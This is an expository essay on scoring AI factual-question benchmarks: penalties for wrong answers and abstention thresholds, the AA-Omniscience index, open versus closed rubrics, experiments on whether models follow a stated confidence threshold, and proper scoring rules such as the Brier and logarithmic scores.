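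Philosophers reached the same formula by assigning values to William James's two aims. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, imagines a scholar who loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. A true belief is worth *R* to her, a false one −*W*, and having no belief about a statement 0. Her beliefs have the highest expected value if she believes every statement with a probability above *W*/(*R* + *W*) and none below it. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, derives the same threshold and gives an example where a true belief is worth 1 and a false one −2, so believing a statement has positive expected value if it is more than two-thirds likely. Setting *R* to 1 and *W* to *L* gives the threshold for a quiz with penalties.

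The Lockean thesis leaves its threshold unexplained. On this account, the threshold depends on how much worse it is to be wrong than to have no opinion, compared with how much better it is to be right. Dorst treats degrees of belief as fundamental and full beliefs as bets based on them, whereas Easwaran thinks full beliefs are fundamental and the probabilities are only a mathematical summary of them.

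The threshold also explains the preface paradox. Dr. Truthlove has written a carefully researched book and believes every claim in it. She also knows that all earlier books on the subject contained errors, so she writes in the preface that this one surely does too. Each belief seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

The ten questions produce the same situation. With *L* = 1, the system should answer the first six. If the questions are independent, the probability that all six answers are right is about 0.28, so the statement "at least one of my six answers is wrong" has a probability of 0.72. If the grader also scored that statement, including it would add 0.43 points on average. The report with the highest expected score would then contain seven statements that cannot all be true.

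Easwaran's argument for tolerating such sets doesn't depend on averages. Suppose a lottery has three tickets and exactly one will win. Someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose is right twice and wrong once, whichever ticket wins, and so scores 2*R* − *W*. If *W* is less than 2*R*, this score is positive, so the person is certain to do better than someone who has no opinion about any of the tickets, even though one of the person's beliefs must be false.

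Easwaran calls a belief set strongly coherent if no other set would do at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. He proves that a person who believes exactly the statements above the threshold has such a set, provided that every situation has a probability above zero. A person can therefore hold a large, inconsistent set of beliefs without any fault in how they weigh truth against error. Strong coherence still rules out a direct contradiction if *W* is greater than *R*, because believing both a statement and its negation always earns *R* − *W*, which is less than believing neither would earn.

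Whether *W* must be greater than *R* is disputed. Dorst assumes it must be, since believing both sides of a contradiction is clearly less accurate than believing neither. Siscoe reports that Steinberger and Skipper object that a concern for accuracy alone can't explain why. The theory was supposed to derive what is rational from what is accurate, but here a judgment about what is rational seems to determine how accuracy is measured. The dispute matters less on a quiz, because the grader can forbid answering both "yes" and "no" to the same question. The penalty can then be below 1, and a penalty of 0 gives plain accuracy.

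Others object that a lucky guess shouldn't count as much as knowledge. Siscoe describes a proposal by Dutant and Fitelson that gives credit for a belief only if the person is in a position to know it. On this view, someone with a lottery ticket shouldn't believe it has lost before the result is out, however many tickets there are, because nobody can know that yet. The view still allows an author to believe every claim in a book and also believe that the book contains a mistake. A grader with only an answer key could not apply this standard.

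### When silence scores higher

A system that never answers always scores 0 under these rules, which makes it a useful baseline. Suppose a system answers a share *k* of the questions and has a truth ratio *r*. It gets *kr* right and *k*(1 − *r*) wrong, so its average score per question is

*kr* − *Lk*(1 − *r*) = *k*(1 + *L*)(*r* − *t*).

This is positive exactly when *r* exceeds *t*. As Ravikumar puts it, a system beats always abstaining exactly when its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above the threshold. To show the effect, he applied two penalties to Wei and colleagues' published SimpleQA results for eight models. The truth ratios here are calculated from the same figures.

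| Model | Correct | Wrong | Truth ratio | Score with *L* = 1 | Score with *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 47.0% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 38.6% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 44.5% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 38.9% | −13.4 | −50.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 8.7% | −81.9 | −172.4 |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 11.3% | −55.3 | −118.7 |
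| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 22.8% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% | −14.5 | −34.1 |

Every model scores below 0, because none was right on even half of the questions it attempted. GPT-4o ranks second by accuracy but sixth with *L* = 1, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. With *L* = 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first, although o1-preview's answers were about twice as likely to be right.

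This odd result follows from the formula. When a system's truth ratio is below the threshold, answering more questions makes its score more negative, so the models that answer least rank highest. The order of negative scores is therefore a poor guide to which model to consult. Someone for whom an error does twice as much harm as a right answer does good would have done better, on these questions, to consult none of them.

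A positive score doesn't mean that a system is answering the right questions, either. In the ten-question example with *L* = 1, answering everything earns 2.28 points, although the last three answers each lose points on average. With *L* = 3, answering everything scores far below 0, even though the first four answers each gain points on average. Comparing a system's score with the 0 it would get for answering nothing tests how it currently chooses which questions to answer, so a system that scores below 0 may still have useful knowledge.

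### The Omniscience Index

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers in a prominent test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search engine or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. It says that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better.

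A language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of each (so that *p* here is a count and not a probability), the score is

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. A partially correct answer earns 0. For example, if a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place and the right answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partially correct. A vague answer therefore can't score better than abstaining.

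When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0, so a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although it was right on 36% of the questions and Grok 4 and GPT-5 were both right on 39%. Claude led because it gave fewer wrong answers. The published rates imply that it was wrong on about 31% of the questions, Grok on about 39% and GPT-5 on about 49%, which gave GPT-5 a score of roughly −10.

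Scores have risen a lot since then. In the standings for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which appeared in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so these figures if anything understate the rise since 2025. Developers could have trained on the questions that are public, but across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

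Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", defined as *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), which estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This can be very different from the share of a model's answers that are wrong, though the two are easy to confuse. A model that attempts every question and gives no partially correct answers has a hallucination rate of 100%, whether it gets 10% of the questions right or 99%.

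The most accurate models can therefore have very high hallucination rates. Shortly after the launch, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with a score of 13 and was 14 percentage points more accurate than Grok 4. So it was right on about 53% of the questions and wrong on about 40%, which gives a hallucination rate of around 85%. GPT-5 gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones, but its hallucination rate was slightly lower, at 81%.

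The same thing happens in the current standings. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, at 68%. Its score of 46 implies that it answered 22% of the questions wrong. That is 69% of the questions it did not get right, but only about a quarter of its definite answers.

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by answering fewer questions. In the ten-question example, answering everything gives a rate of 100%, answering the first six gives about 21%, and answering only question 1 gives about 0.1%. In Artificial Analysis' standings of August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest, 4%, but it is not in the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

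More surprisingly, learning something can raise a model's hallucination rate. If the model correctly answers a question it used to decline, its number of wrong answers stays the same while its number of responses that are not correct falls. This matters because the hallucination rate now affects an overall ranking. According to Raschka, version 5.0 of the company's general Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the "non-hallucination rate", presumably 100% minus the hallucination rate.

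If the index adds these parts, Fable 5.1 would gain almost nothing by correctly answering another 1% of all the questions, taken from those it now declines. The increase in accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index, but the hallucination rate would rise from about 69% to 71%, which would subtract 0.11. The Omniscience Index doesn't have this fault, since another correct answer always raises it.

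### Choosing the penalty

The order of the leading models depends on the penalty. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. Fable 5.1 is well ahead with no penalty, but the two draw level when a wrong answer costs about half a point. With *L* = 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. With *L* = 9, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable about −130, so a user who needed that much reliability would do better with silence than with Fable's answers. (Both models might answer less if they knew the penalty was so high.)

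No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of an elevator. They call the 50% threshold arguably better than the usual 0%, but not appropriate everywhere. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, which is the correct order under any penalty above 0.

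Dorst finds the same variation in ordinary talk about what people think. Suppose Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and 520 other people hold one each. Most people would say they think Steve will win if asked who will win, though his chance is only 48%. But they would say they think he will lose if asked whether he will win or lose. Dorst attributes the difference to what each question implies about how bad a wrong answer would be. "Who will win?" invites a guess, so it lowers the penalty for naming the wrong person. In Dorst's model, lowering the penalty from 2 to 0.923 brings the threshold down to 48%.

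If the penalty depends on how a model is used, the people harmed by its errors are better placed to set it than the evaluator or the developer. An evaluator can make this possible by publishing the shares of right, wrong and missing answers, from which anyone can work out a score for any penalty. Ravikumar recommends publishing scores for a range of thresholds, so that developers can use the ranking that matches how serious a failure would be for them. But these scores are calculated from answers the models have already given, so they can't show how the models would answer if told the penalty, which is a reason to state it in the question.

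Very large penalties require a very accurate answer key. Suppose the key marks the right answer wrong on a share *e* of the questions. A system that knows everything then has a truth ratio of 1 − *e*, and if the threshold is higher than that, it scores lower than a system that answers nothing. Ravikumar cites an audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. If all of these errors marked right answers wrong, any penalty above about 14 would give a system that knows everything a score below 0. In the virology questions, where the audit found errors in 57%, a penalty of 1 would be enough.

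Larger penalties also make results noisier, because a few wrong answers can outweigh many right ones. In the ten-question example with *L* = 1, the best strategy earns 3.88 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 if the questions are independent. With *L* = 9, it earns 1.40 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. An evaluator who uses a high penalty therefore needs many more questions to tell two systems apart.

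Even a well-chosen penalty treats all errors on a question alike. Overstating an elevator's load limit could kill someone, while understating it is mostly a nuisance, but both errors get the same penalty. To reflect the difference, a score would have to weigh each error by how serious it is, and evaluators would often disagree about that.

Scores that penalize wrong answers can also hide who goes without an answer. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that declines medical questions in Swahili because it knows too little to answer them. Abstaining is the right choice for the model, and the penalty rewards it, but Swahili speakers still get less help than English speakers. He recommends reporting abstention rates separately for each language and group, along with accuracy on the questions attempted, and comparing questions of equal difficulty. If the model abstains more often on one group's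 questions, though it would have answered them just as well, that group is losing answers it could have had.

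## Telling the system the penalty in advance

If the right penalty varies from one use to another, a system can adapt only if it knows the penalty. Suppose nobody tells the system in the ten-question example how the grader treats errors. If it assumes that only right answers count, it answers every question, and under a hidden penalty of 3 it scores −5.44 instead of the 2.56 it could have earned. If it assumes a penalty of 3 and the grader only counts right answers, it scores 3.64 instead of 6.14. Both losses come from wrong assumptions about the grader, not from gaps in the system's knowledge of the questions.

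Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the question. They call this an open rubric, and they call it a closed rubric when the question leaves the scoring out. Students know when they are sitting an exam and usually know whether wrong answers lose marks, so they guess more in exams than in ordinary conversation. Under a closed rubric, a model has no way to distinguish an exam from a conversation. They propose adding open rubrics to the benchmarks developers already compete on, because leaderboards rarely include separate tests for hallucination.

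### Stating a penalty or a reward

An open rubric can state a penalty for errors or a reward for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues chose the reward for their experiment, which they consider easier to understand. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reuses their wording. At a threshold of 75%, the question ends with the instruction "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and a note that abstaining counts as 75% correct. At a threshold of 0, the instruction is "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure."

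The table applies this reward, and the equivalent penalty of 3 points, to the ten questions.

| Strategy | Expected points, penalty of 3 | Expected points, 75% credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Answer all ten | −5.44 | 6.14 |
| Answer questions 1 to 4 | 2.56 | 8.14 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 7.50 |

The order is the same in both columns, and the gaps in the right column are a quarter of those in the left. If a rubric states both a threshold and a penalty, the two must match. Moon notes that the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues paired a 75% threshold with a 2-point penalty, although that penalty gives a threshold of two-thirds.

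Telling models the scoring rule can reverse their ranking. Under a closed rubric, o4-mini was more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-5-mini, which declined most of the questions. When Kalai and colleagues told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. The increase implies that roughly 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra guesses were right, slightly more than the 7% it needed to match o4-mini.

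### An experiment with four frontier models

The main experiment in the same paper tests whether a benchmark would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The OpenAI model may have been GPT-5.2, since a copy of the code's instructions, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists that model instead.) They used each model's default settings, so the results are not a controlled comparison between models.

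The technique is a consistency check in which a model answers the question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". When the rubric forbids abstaining, the model instead picks the better of its two answers.

The table gives the average score per question without the check and then with it. *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer.

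| Model | Rule not stated, *L* = 0 | Rule not stated, *L* = 1 | Rule stated, *L* = 0 | Rule stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

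Every model scores lower on plain accuracy (the first column) with the check. Judging by these figures, the check cut Gemini's wrong answers from 28% of the questions to 9%, but also cut its right answers from 71% to 61%, so about a third of the answers it withheld were right. Withholding them all is worthwhile if the penalty for errors is substantial, but a developer who is judged on accuracy would leave the check out.

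When the rule was stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty tested, including 3 and 9. But the second column shows that the check would have helped even with a hidden penalty of 1, so that benefit doesn't depend on stating the penalty. The open rubric extends the benefit to *L* = 0, but there the gain comes from choosing between two guesses rather than abstaining when they conflict.

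Stating the penalty also raised scores without the check. With *L* = 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, but Gemini's rose only from 0.43 to 0.46. As the stated threshold increased, the models abstained more in all cases but one.

The four models abstained far too rarely. Without the check, all of them scored below 0 at the higher penalties, so each would have done better by declining every question. With *L* = 3, the scores ranged from −0.05 for Gemini to −0.31 for GPT-5. With *L* = 9, they ranged from −1.01 for Claude to −1.50 for Gemini, which had scored highest at every lower penalty.

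These scores put an upper limit on how often the models' answers were right. The average score, as given earlier, is *k*(1 + *L*)(*r* − *t*), so a score of −1.50 with *L* = 9 means the truth ratio *r* was at most 0.75. At least a quarter of Gemini's answers were therefore wrong, although its instructions were to answer only when its chance of error was below 10%. By the same reasoning, none of the four models was right on more than 80% of the questions it answered.

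Kalai and colleagues attribute these results to strong overconfidence. A model that wrongly believes it is 95% likely to be right will lose points even if it follows the instruction. But a model with sensible beliefs would also lose points if it ignored the number in the instruction, and we can't tell from the scores alone which failure occurred.

### What following a threshold requires

Moon, an independent researcher, designed a study to separate them. A system complies with a stated threshold if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right is above it. To do this, and to gain points by doing it, a system has to meet three requirements:

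- It must treat abstaining as an available reply.
- It must compare the threshold with a probability of being right.
- It must have a usable estimate of that probability, and use it.

An abstention rate is evidence mainly about the first of these. In the ten-question example, a system that complies with a threshold of 0.75 answers questions 1 to 4 and earns 2.56 points on average. A system that answers questions 7 to 10 also abstains on 60% of the questions but loses 7.2 points. Another system might answer questions 1 to 4 whatever the threshold, and would look compliant if tested only at 0.75.

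Testing several thresholds gives stronger evidence. A compliant system would never decline a question at a threshold of 0.5 and then answer it at 0.9, because a probability too low for the easier standard is also too low for the harder one. Moon calls decisions that follow this rule monotone. The test works without anyone knowing what the system believes, as long as its beliefs stay the same when the threshold changes. Passing doesn't prove compliance, since a system that always answers also passes.

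Moon ran these tests on four openly published models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Each model supplied three checkpoints, which are versions saved at different stages of training, for a total of 12. These were the version trained on example replies, the version trained further on preferences between replies, and the final release. Moon used 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 500 questions from PopQA, which covers subjects ranging from obscure to famous.

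### Abstention followed the format

With Kalai and colleagues' rule at *t* = 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored below 0, as the frontier models had. Moon then added one line after the rule: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." On a subset of 500 questions, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. When the prompt contained no scoring rule, the line still raised the rate from 4% to 54%.

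With the line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should make a system more cautious. The table gives abstention rates in percent, averaged over the 12 checkpoints and for some individual models, including two larger ones.

| Model | Rule only: *t* = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Rule and line: *t* = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
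|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40 | 36 | 37 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

The checkpoint already abstains 93% of the time, so it has little room to abstain more. But abstention didn't rise without the line either, when there was plenty of room. It also rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions with the line in place.

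The added line both tells the model how to abstain and restricts the form of its reply, and the experiment can't fully separate these effects. But asking only for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%, while inviting the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, raised it to 55%. Two paraphrases of the same 75% rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Small changes in wording therefore changed the abstention rate much more than the threshold did.

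In the monotonicity test without the line, checkpoints made decisions that broke the order on between 1.4% and 40.1% of questions, with an average of 13.5%. No compliant system with fixed beliefs could have made those decisions. Moon does not call these percentages failure rates, because reading a different threshold might change a model's beliefs, and some reversals could be noise.

With the line, the decisions were almost perfectly monotone, but mainly because the models declined nearly everything. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at *t* = 0.5. This would be compliant if it believed that each of those answers was more likely wrong than right. When Moon forced it to answer them, it got 32% right. That belief would therefore have been reasonable on average, but with better estimates the model would have picked out the questions worth answering.

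### Giving the model the probability

A model could fail to follow a threshold simply because it doesn't know how likely it is to be right. To test this, Moon prompted the model on 50 questions with its own earlier answer, a probability that the answer was correct, and the rule, and asked it whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, for example, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%.

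Moon measured how much the tendency to answer dropped from the lower threshold to the higher one when the stated probability lay between them, then subtracted the corresponding drop when that probability lay outside them. A system that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

A system that responds gradually around the right thresholds would also score well below 1, so Moon estimated the probability at which each checkpoint switched from abstaining to answering. The final version of OLMo 3 switched at 0.55, close to the threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.9 moved the switch only to 0.68. For Tulu 3, the switch moved in the wrong direction, from 0.11 to 0.05.

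The results are less clear for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, because they gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability. When Moon removed the question and answer, leaving only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.182, and one Tulu 3 checkpoint reached 0.51. Some models can therefore apply a threshold when given only numbers but don't apply it to their own answers.

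Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, two of the larger models, did respond to the threshold in the version with real answers, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But being able to compare two numbers was not enough when they had to answer questions without a supplied probability. There, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, even with the abstention line.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

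If a model doesn't apply the threshold reliably, a separate program can. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question, then showed it its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. Moon took the probability the model assigned to "true" as a raw confidence signal and converted it into a probability of being right, using results on questions whose correct answers were known. The program released an answer only if the converted probability was above *t*.

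Under this arrangement, a higher threshold can never lead to more answers. The program released 46% of the answers at *t* = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. On the scale where abstaining earns 0, it beat the models' own decisions with the abstention line by 0.13 points per question at *t* = 0.5. The two did not clearly differ at 0.75. At 0.9 the program led by 0.06 points, but changing the grades of about three replies per checkpoint would have erased that lead.

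The advantage at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions rather than choosing them better. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, those with the highest confidence signal were right only slightly more often than those the models had chosen to give, and the difference could have been due to chance.

For those results, the conversion from raw confidence to probability was fitted to the same kinds of question it was tested on. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program released 29% of the answers at *t* = 0.75 and scored below 0. It also did worse than the abstention line, by about 0.28 points per question. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still beat the line at *t* = 0.5. Presumably, answers with the same raw confidence were wrong more often on PopQA. Anyone using an external threshold therefore needs known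 answers to questions like the ones users will ask, and may not have them.

### Training models to follow the threshold

Moon also tried to train the final version of OLMo 3 to comply, using 2,276 TriviaQA questions. The training examples stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 and showed the model answering only when its converted probability was higher. (Other examples had no rule or told it never to abstain, and there it always answered.)

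The trained model had not learned a general rule for when to answer. It should have answered more questions at lower thresholds, but it answered 31% of the test questions at *t* = 0.5 and only 17% at 0.3, a threshold not used in training. At 0.75 it answered 1% and did no better than a system that always abstains. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question removed most of this caution, raising the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%.

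The examples may have been part of the problem, since only 3.3% of those with a threshold of 0.9 showed the model answering. Another version, which Moon trained on four thresholds, behaved more sensibly, answering 64% of the questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It scored above 0 at 0.4 and 0.6, which it had not seen in training. It failed a test that Moon had fixed beforehand, which compared its decisions at each new threshold with those of the external program, but a system can comply with a threshold without agreeing with that program. The more serious failure is that the request for short replies again made the model answer 93% of the questions. Moon trained this version only once, and on 50% more examples, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the extra thresholds.

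Even when training changes which questions a model declines, the model may not have learned anything about its own knowledge. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples based on another model's confidence, and it chose which questions to answer about as well as when the examples used its own. It seems to have learned which questions are generally hard. On a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, examples based on its own confidence worked better, and training raised its score from −0.054 to 0.088 at a threshold of 0.75, which it had not seen in training. That result comes from a single training run and 500 questions, but it is evidence against the claim that training can't help. Reinforcement learning, which rewards abstaining directly, is a separate approach.

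### Why the studies differ

The frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, and the small open models mostly did not. The wording can't explain the difference, because Moon used the same rule. The questions probably don't explain it either, because on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, the four final open models again showed no clear increase in abstention between thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9.

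Size is a more plausible explanation. In three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model responded more to the threshold when given the probability. The frontier models also reason at length before they answer, which could help them apply a rule. Moon tested a reasoning version of OLMo 3, which abstained on 35% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and 38% at 0.9. With only 100 questions, the true change could be from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 12.

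Moon summarises other studies whose results fall between these. In RiskEval, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty, but that scores improved when they afterwards applied a threshold to the models' stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that large models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but did not follow it closely. GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, where a compliant system would decline only those it was almost sure to get wrong. They also found that confidence predicted abstention, and showed in one model that it was a cause. This suggests that a model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain and still set the cutoff in the wrong place.

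I-CALM, a 2026 study by Zong and colleagues, found that models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors, though the two are equivalent for anyone maximising points. This seems to conflict with Moon's results, where the threshold was stated as a reward and raising it changed little. Moon suggests that the existence of a reward may affect models more than its size does. Kalai and colleagues report that a small test with penalties gave results similar to those with rewards.

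Some of the differences may come from grading. Both main experiments used a language model as the grader, GPT-4.1 for the frontier models and a Qwen model for the open ones. Moon's grader agreed with human-checked labels on 97% of a random sample of replies. But many replies it counted as abstentions did not say so in their first sentence, and a simpler program that searched that sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost no abstentions in three of the four model families. The choice of grader could also change whether the models appeared to withhold more right answers than their own confidence signal would have. The main findings about format and threshold are more reliable, though the evidence that Moon planned the tests in advance is partly self-reported.

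The studies suggest using abstention rates to detect failures to comply. A system that abstains less as the threshold rises isn't complying, unless its beliefs changed or the difference is noise. A system that abstains more may be complying, or it may just be declining more questions of any kind. A high abstention rate at one threshold is even weaker evidence of compliance, since one line about the reply format can produce it. A good score doesn't establish compliance either. OLMo 2 32B earned 0.33 points per question at *t* = 0.75 under the rule alone, but it abstained slightly less at 0.9 than at 0.5. Moon therefore recommends that evaluators also report whether decisions respond to the threshold and which questions the system answers.

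### When nobody states a threshold

Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, because people who ask a model about an elevator's load limit do not usually tell it to answer only if it is 99% sure. A model that follows every stated threshold could still guess the load limit if nobody told it that a mistake would be dangerous.

An evaluator could test for this by hiding the penalty and varying it by subject, so that a model has to work out how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues mention this possibility but note that harms are difficult to assess, and open rubrics were meant to spare the evaluator from having to assess them.

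Open rubrics are still useful for finding out why a model fails. If it guesses about the elevator but abstains when told that the threshold is 99%, it can recognise its uncertainty and has misjudged the stakes. If it guesses in both cases, judging the stakes better might not help. A company that builds a product on the model could put a threshold in the model's standing instructions so that users wouldn't have to, but this works only if the model follows it.

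An open rubric of this kind also has only three categories: right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A reply that begins "I would guess" gets the same score as a confident one, although the phrase helps the user judge how far to trust the answer. Kalai and colleagues would like evaluations to take such phrases into account.

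## Scoring stated probabilities: the Brier and logarithmic scores

An answer-or-abstain rule reveals little about how sure a system is, so a grader can ask for a probability with every answer. The grader then needs a formula to turn probabilities into points, and some formulas give the system a reason to state a probability it does not believe.

In the formulas below, *p* is the system's believed probability that its answer is right, and *q* is the probability it states. The outcome *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

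### Why the obvious formula fails

The simplest formula, the linear score, is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster, Skylar, who believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports these probabilities, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims that sun is certain, her expected score rises to 0.70, so she gains by exaggerating.

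When an answer can only be right or wrong, the expected linear score is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*.

The expected score rises steadily with *q* if *p* is above 0.5 and falls steadily if *p* is below 0.5. The best report is therefore 1 or 0, however unsure the system is, unless *p* is exactly 0.5, in which case every report does equally well.

Weather services faced this problem long before anyone scored language models. *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* (Norton, 2017) describes how the American meteorologist Glenn Brier and his colleague Roger Allen found that forecasts depended on how the office graded them. A forecaster who had to name a single temperature scored best by giving the most probable one if the office counted exact hits, the median if it averaged the sizes of the errors, and the mean if it averaged the squared errors.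 In 1950, Brier proposed asking for probabilities instead and scoring them so that forecasters could not gain by "playing the system".

### Two scores that reward honest reports

For a single claim, the Brier score is the squared gap (*q* − *y*)², so lower is better. A system that states 0.7 loses 0.09 points if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for all possible outcomes, which doubles the figure for a yes-or-no question.)

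To find the best report, take the expected loss and rearrange it:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The system cannot change *p*(1 − *p*) by reporting differently. The other term, (*q* − *p*)², is 0 when the system states what it believes and positive otherwise. Only the honest report therefore minimizes the expected loss, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. The second term is also the extra expected loss from misreporting, so a system that believes 0.95 and states 0.70 loses an extra 0.0625 points on average.

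The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to *q* is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is negative below *q* = *p* and positive above it. The expected loss is therefore lowest only at *q* = *p*, so this score is strictly proper too.

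The table gives the expected loss per question for four ways of reporting on the ten questions. The linear score is also written as a loss, the distance between *q* and *y*.

| Report | Linear | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The honest probabilities | 0.299 | 0.150 | 0.456 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Certain that every answer is right | 0.386 | 0.386 | infinite |
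| Certain that 1 to 7 are right and 8 to 10 wrong | 0.226 | 0.226 | infinite |

Hedging at 0.5 and claiming certainty both score worse than the honest report under the two proper scores. Under the linear score, the report in the last row scores better than the honest one.

The Brier score squares the distance between *q* and *y*, and Joyce shows in *Accuracy and Coherence* that no other power gives a proper score. With a higher power, the system should move its report towards 0.5, and with a lower one, away from it. If the system believes 0.70, its best report is about 0.60 when the power is 3 and about 0.84 when it is 1.5.

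There are infinitely many proper scores, and Joyce gives a recipe for making them. An evaluator can choose almost any loss for true claims that falls smoothly as the stated probability *q* rises, and propriety then fixes the loss for false claims, apart from a constant. For instance, if the loss for a true claim is (1 − *q*)³, the loss for a false one must be (3*q*² − 2*q*³)/2, apart from that constant.

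All these results assume that the system optimizes its expected score, which a forecaster trying to finish first in a contest does not always do.

### Confident errors

The same report is best under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, but their penalties differ greatly when the system was almost sure of a wrong answer.

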